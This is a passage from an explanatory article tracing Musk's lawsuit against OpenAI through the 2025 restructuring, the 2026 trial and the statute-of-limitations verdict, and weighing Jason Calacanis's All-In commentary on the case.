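Musk had also asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the conversion until a trial. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win, or at least that he had raised serious questions and that the balance of hardship strongly favoured him. According to Chan Loui, the judge asked at a February hearing why the nonprofit couldn't keep raising money as it was. OpenAI's side answered that investors would not provide the capital unless the nonprofit gave up control.

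Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. She found that Musk had not met the high standard for one, and thought the evidence of a contract or charitable trust could support either side. But she accepted that serious harm would result if a charity used the public's money to turn itself into a for-profit business, and she offered an early trial on that part of the case.

Both sides claimed the ruling as a success, with some reason. OpenAI could keep planning the conversion, while Musk's most important claim survived. OpenAI's investors now had to consider that a trial might undo the deal after they had paid for it.

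### The reversal of 5 May 2025

Two months later, on 5 May, OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' returns.

OpenAI said it decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped organise the Not For Private Gain campaign, gives the attorneys general more of the credit. They rejected the December proposal, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. This seems likely, since they had the power to sue and the judge had just declined to stop the conversion on Musk's behalf. Musk's lawsuit and bid probably helped by making the original plan harder to carry out, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of the former employees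 and charities who also objected.

Critics soon doubted how much OpenAI had conceded. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) gave details of a letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May. The letter confirmed that the nonprofit could fire the new company's directors. It also said that the nonprofit would swap its existing economic interest for shares and would have "access to" the company's technology. Lovely took this access to mean that the nonprofit would license the technology rather than own it.

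The directors' duties would also change. Under the capped-profit company's operating agreement, the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, but directors of the new company would have to balance the two. The nonprofit could remove a director who neglected the mission, but it could not require directors to put the mission first unless the company's charter required it. Not For Private Gain concluded that five of the six safeguards it had listed in April were still at risk under the new plan, and that the other, the profit caps, would disappear. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, Chan Loui and the host, Rob Wiblin, argued that the result would depend on what the attorneys general now demanded, such as watertight contracts and a majority of truly independent directors.

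OpenAI's lawyers also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the company's unusual structure. Lovely thought this contradicted earlier reports that investors had offered more money in the October round than OpenAI could accept. Both can be true, since some investors may have stayed away while others offered more than enough. But if OpenAI could raise all the money it needed, it is difficult to argue that nonprofit control had made the mission impracticable.

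SoftBank's reaction to the reversal also bears on Calacanis's poison pill. SoftBank had committed $30 billion and could take back $10 billion of it if the restructuring did not go ahead. Its finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed". At least for SoftBank, then, the condition had never really required OpenAI to remove the nonprofit, and it was enough to end the caps and offer a familiar kind of share. This makes OpenAI's claim in December that it needed to end nonprofit control to raise money look doubtful.

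The reversal answered part of the complaint about OpenAI's mission but none of Musk's complaint as a donor, because it gave him no shares or money. Musk did not drop the case. Siegler noted in *Not a Normal Company* that Musk's lawyer made clear the next day that the case would continue.

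## The restructuring, the trial and the verdict, October 2025 to 2026

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The capped-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit got about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

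The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group, although Microsoft owns slightly more of it. The nonprofit has a special right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so the other shareholders can't outvote it on these decisions. In practice, its control depends on how willing its own directors are to act against the company, and the two boards have mostly the same members.

OpenAI valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, more than the $97.4 billion Musk had bid in February. Musk's bid would also have bought control, which the nonprofit kept. But the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps. In partial exchange, it got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

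The recapitalisation addressed neither of the complaints Calacanis had made on All-In. It gave Musk no shares and did not commit OpenAI to publishing its models.

### Musk's interview on All-In

Musk came on the show that week. In All-In's *Elon Musk*, a co-host noted that the California attorney general's letter allowing the restructuring did not interfere with Musk's lawsuit. Musk said that he expected a jury trial in February or March and that he had "a mountain of evidence" that OpenAI began as an open-source nonprofit.

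Calacanis then suggested that $50 million put into a start-up would rightfully have bought at least half of it, and said OpenAI must have offered Musk something like 10 percent in return for his blessing. Musk agreed that the money would have bought half, and said he had thought of the company, named it, recruited the key people and paid for its first three rounds of funding. He did not say whether OpenAI had ever made him an offer.

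Half is far more than the 7 percent Calacanis had proposed a year earlier, and Musk's donations do not justify it. He gave around 30 percent of the donations OpenAI received in its first five years, so he would have had less than a third of the shares even if every donor had received them on equal terms and the researchers had received none. To get to half, he would need a lot of credit for the idea and the recruiting. A founder can negotiate for that credit, but when Musk asked his co-founders for a majority in 2017, they refused.

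Calacanis did not challenge Musk's account, and several parts of it needed challenging:

- Musk said that "open source nonprofit" was the exact description in the incorporation documents. The certificate says only that OpenAI would seek to open source its technology "when applicable".
- He said the documents barred officers and founders from benefiting financially, and that OpenAI had completely violated this. The certificate does have such a rule, but whether anyone broke it depends largely on the disputed price of the 2019 transfer.
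- He said that he could have made OpenAI a commercial company and that the choice was "totally at my discretion". That may have been true in 2015, but by 2017 his co-founders could refuse him.

Musk also dismissed the open models that OpenAI had released that August as broken, and asked whether anyone used them. Calacanis answered that nobody did, although developers were running them in large numbers. The models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them, but OpenAI did not publish everything needed to train them. Musk wanted much more, and told a co-host that OpenAI should open source its current models too. Still, the release was a step towards the openness Calacanis had asked for in March 2024.

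Musk said he had wanted OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously and had called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk asked Calacanis whether he had been there, and Calacanis said he had. His answer supports Musk's account of why he wanted a new lab, but it doesn't help establish what the other founders promised Musk about its legal form.

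By the end of the segment, Calacanis was calling OpenAI's change a "Bond villain level flip". He had been much more careful when Altman was the guest in May 2024. He had at least asked Altman to explain the company's change of position, but he asked Musk no comparable question.

### The bailout question

Calacanis was also sceptical about OpenAI's spending. He asked Musk how Altman could possibly raise $1.4 trillion for data centres, and Musk replied that he thought Altman meant it.

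In November the show discussed whether OpenAI would need a bailout. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for data centres, then withdrawn the remark. Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees. Sacks, by then the White House's AI adviser, said publicly there would be no federal bailout for the industry.

A bailout would be a much larger public subsidy than the tax deductions the hosts had complained about in 2024. But whether OpenAI can pay its bills has no bearing on whether it wronged Musk or the charity. If anything, the size of the bills supports OpenAI's side of the older argument. Its spending plans came to roughly 10,000 times the donations the nonprofit had collected by 2020, so it could not have built anything on this scale as a charity funded by donations. This doesn't answer Calacanis's narrower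 point from March 2024, that OpenAI could have raised money from investors without closing its models.

### What Musk asked the court for

At a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April.

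Calacanis had guessed that OpenAI would offer Musk a settlement. The Ringer (2026) describes reports that Musk instead contacted OpenAI's founders two days before the trial to propose one. Brockman turned him down, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". This doesn't rule out an earlier offer from OpenAI, but there is no good evidence of one on the terms Calacanis imagined.

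Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their gains. The Decoder put those gains at $134 billion, Ruwitch (2026) at up to $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, at up to $180 billion. All of these figures are thousands of times what Musk gave, because they were based on the defendants' gains rather than his losses.

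Earlier in April, Musk had asked that any money go to OpenAI's charity. This was a much better remedy than giving Musk shares, as Calacanis had proposed. It also made the case harder to dismiss as Musk's attempt to get rich from OpenAI, though he still owned a competitor that would benefit if OpenAI were in trouble.

The charity would have gained less than the headline figures because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group. For every $100 the company paid the nonprofit, the nonprofit's shares would have lost roughly $26 in value, leaving it about $74 better off. The other shareholders, including many who bought in long after 2019, would have borne that $74. Money from Microsoft would not have lowered the value of OpenAI's shares.

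### The evidence at trial

Musk testified from 28 to 30 April, and the trial lasted about three weeks. Much of the evidence concerned claims that Calacanis had made or accepted on the show.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued Musk's donations had no conditions attached. They questioned Birchall, Musk's money manager, about whether the gifts were restricted. This was a central issue because Calacanis had treated the promise of a nonprofit as something OpenAI owed its donors, while the legal question is what terms a particular donor attached to a particular gift. Musk accepted that he had given $38 million, not the $50 million Calacanis was still citing in October.

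The jury heard about Musk's proposals in early 2018 to take a majority stake in OpenAI or make it part of Tesla, which the other founders rejected. Altman also testified about Musk's efforts to get control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's willingness to put OpenAI inside a publicly traded car company is further evidence that he objected mainly to who ended up in charge.

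The best evidence for Musk was Brockman's diary, in which Brockman admitted that Musk could fairly accuse the others of dishonesty in 2017. A jury could reasonably have believed both that Musk wanted control and that his co-founders misled him when they refused to give it to him. The diary is also the strongest support for Calacanis's talk of betrayal, but it concerns how honest the founders were with each other and is much less useful for showing what the charity lost.

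Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. This weakens the idea that Musk saw those deals as a clear breach when they happened. Musk could answer that he didn't yet know enough to object, which would have helped him argue that he sued in time.

The trial did not address whether OpenAI had become a danger to the public. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the case, even though OpenAI's mission is largely to make powerful AI safe and beneficial.

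### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict against Musk less than two hours later. Ruwitch reports that the verdict interrupted a hearing on what the remedies should be if he won.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, the jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off date under the statute of limitations, which limits how long a person has to bring a claim. The jury's role was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

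The jury needed to answer only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Both answers were about timing, so MLex overstates the verdict when it describes it as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman did not breach Musk's charitable trust. The two answers were also enough to clear Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping with the breach.

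So the court decided that Musk could not recover anything on these claims, whether or not they were true. It did not decide whether his donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise to him, or whether anyone had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. That left unresolved the question that Gonzalez Rogers had said in January was for a jury.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He was right that the jury had not ruled on the merits, but that leaves his accusation unproven. The deadline is also more than a technicality in a case like this, because between 2019 and 2024 investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI and employees took jobs there partly for the equity. It would be unfair to them if a donor could wait to see whether the company succeeded and then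 ask a court to take it apart.

The verdict is particularly awkward for the case as Calacanis presented it, because the wrong he described in March 2024, the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology, happened in 2019. Musk knew about the new company in March 2019 but didn't file his federal lawsuit until August 2024, more than five years later. His first complaint had avoided this problem by dating the breach to 2023. Calacanis's argument that OpenAI clearly betrayed its donors in 2019 makes it harder to explain why Musk waited so long.

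A donor's account of events can be true even if the deadline for suing has passed, so Calacanis can still argue that OpenAI behaved badly in 2019. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the case, so its outcome does not limit their power to enforce the nonprofit's purpose or the conditions they attached to the recapitalisation.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but it is unclear whether he filed. An appeal would probably be difficult, as Gonzalez Rogers suggested, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The date when Musk's claims expired is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's factual findings. He would have a better chance if he showed that the judge made a legal mistake, for example in how she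 explained the deadline to the jury. Even if he won the appeal, the case would probably return to the trial court, where he would still have to prove it.

The dismissal removed a serious obstacle to OpenAI going public. OPB reported that the company was then worth $852 billion and moving towards what could be one of the largest stock market listings ever.

All-In spent most of the first 37 minutes of an earlier episode on Musk's original lawsuit. Its episode of 22 May 2026, four days after the verdict, had no segment on the outcome, according to the chapter list published by All-In (2026), though the list would not show a passing remark. The hosts spent 26 minutes on the share offering planned by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

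### The warning to founders

In June 2026, on *This Week in Startups*, Calacanis gave founders a "final warning" not to trade equity for OpenAI tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and OpenAI charges business customers by the token. In such a trade, a start-up gives OpenAI some of its own shares and gets to use OpenAI's models, instead of receiving cash.

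This advice makes sense for reasons unrelated to Musk. The start-up will use up its tokens, perhaps within months, while OpenAI keeps the shares. Tokens also tie a young company to one supplier when a competitor's model may soon be better or cheaper. Supplying the tokens probably costs OpenAI less than their list price, so it may be getting the shares at a discount. OpenAI could also later decide to copy the product of a company it partly owns.

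However, the advice is too strong as a general rule. A start-up that would have spent the same amount on OpenAI's models anyway loses little by taking tokens for equity, provided the valuation is fair and it can still use other suppliers. Calacanis also has a personal interest, because he makes his living by buying shares in very young companies, and an AI lab that offers them tokens for equity competes with him for those shares.

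His older complaint supports the warning only by giving founders a reason to distrust OpenAI. A founder who believes that OpenAI broke its word to its donors may expect it to treat start-ups the same way. But Musk's difficulty was that he had given money without a signed contract setting out his conditions. A founder who sells shares will have a contract, and can use it to limit what OpenAI learns about the business and how much say it gets. Whether the warning is sound doesn't depend on whether OpenAI kept the promises it made in 2015.
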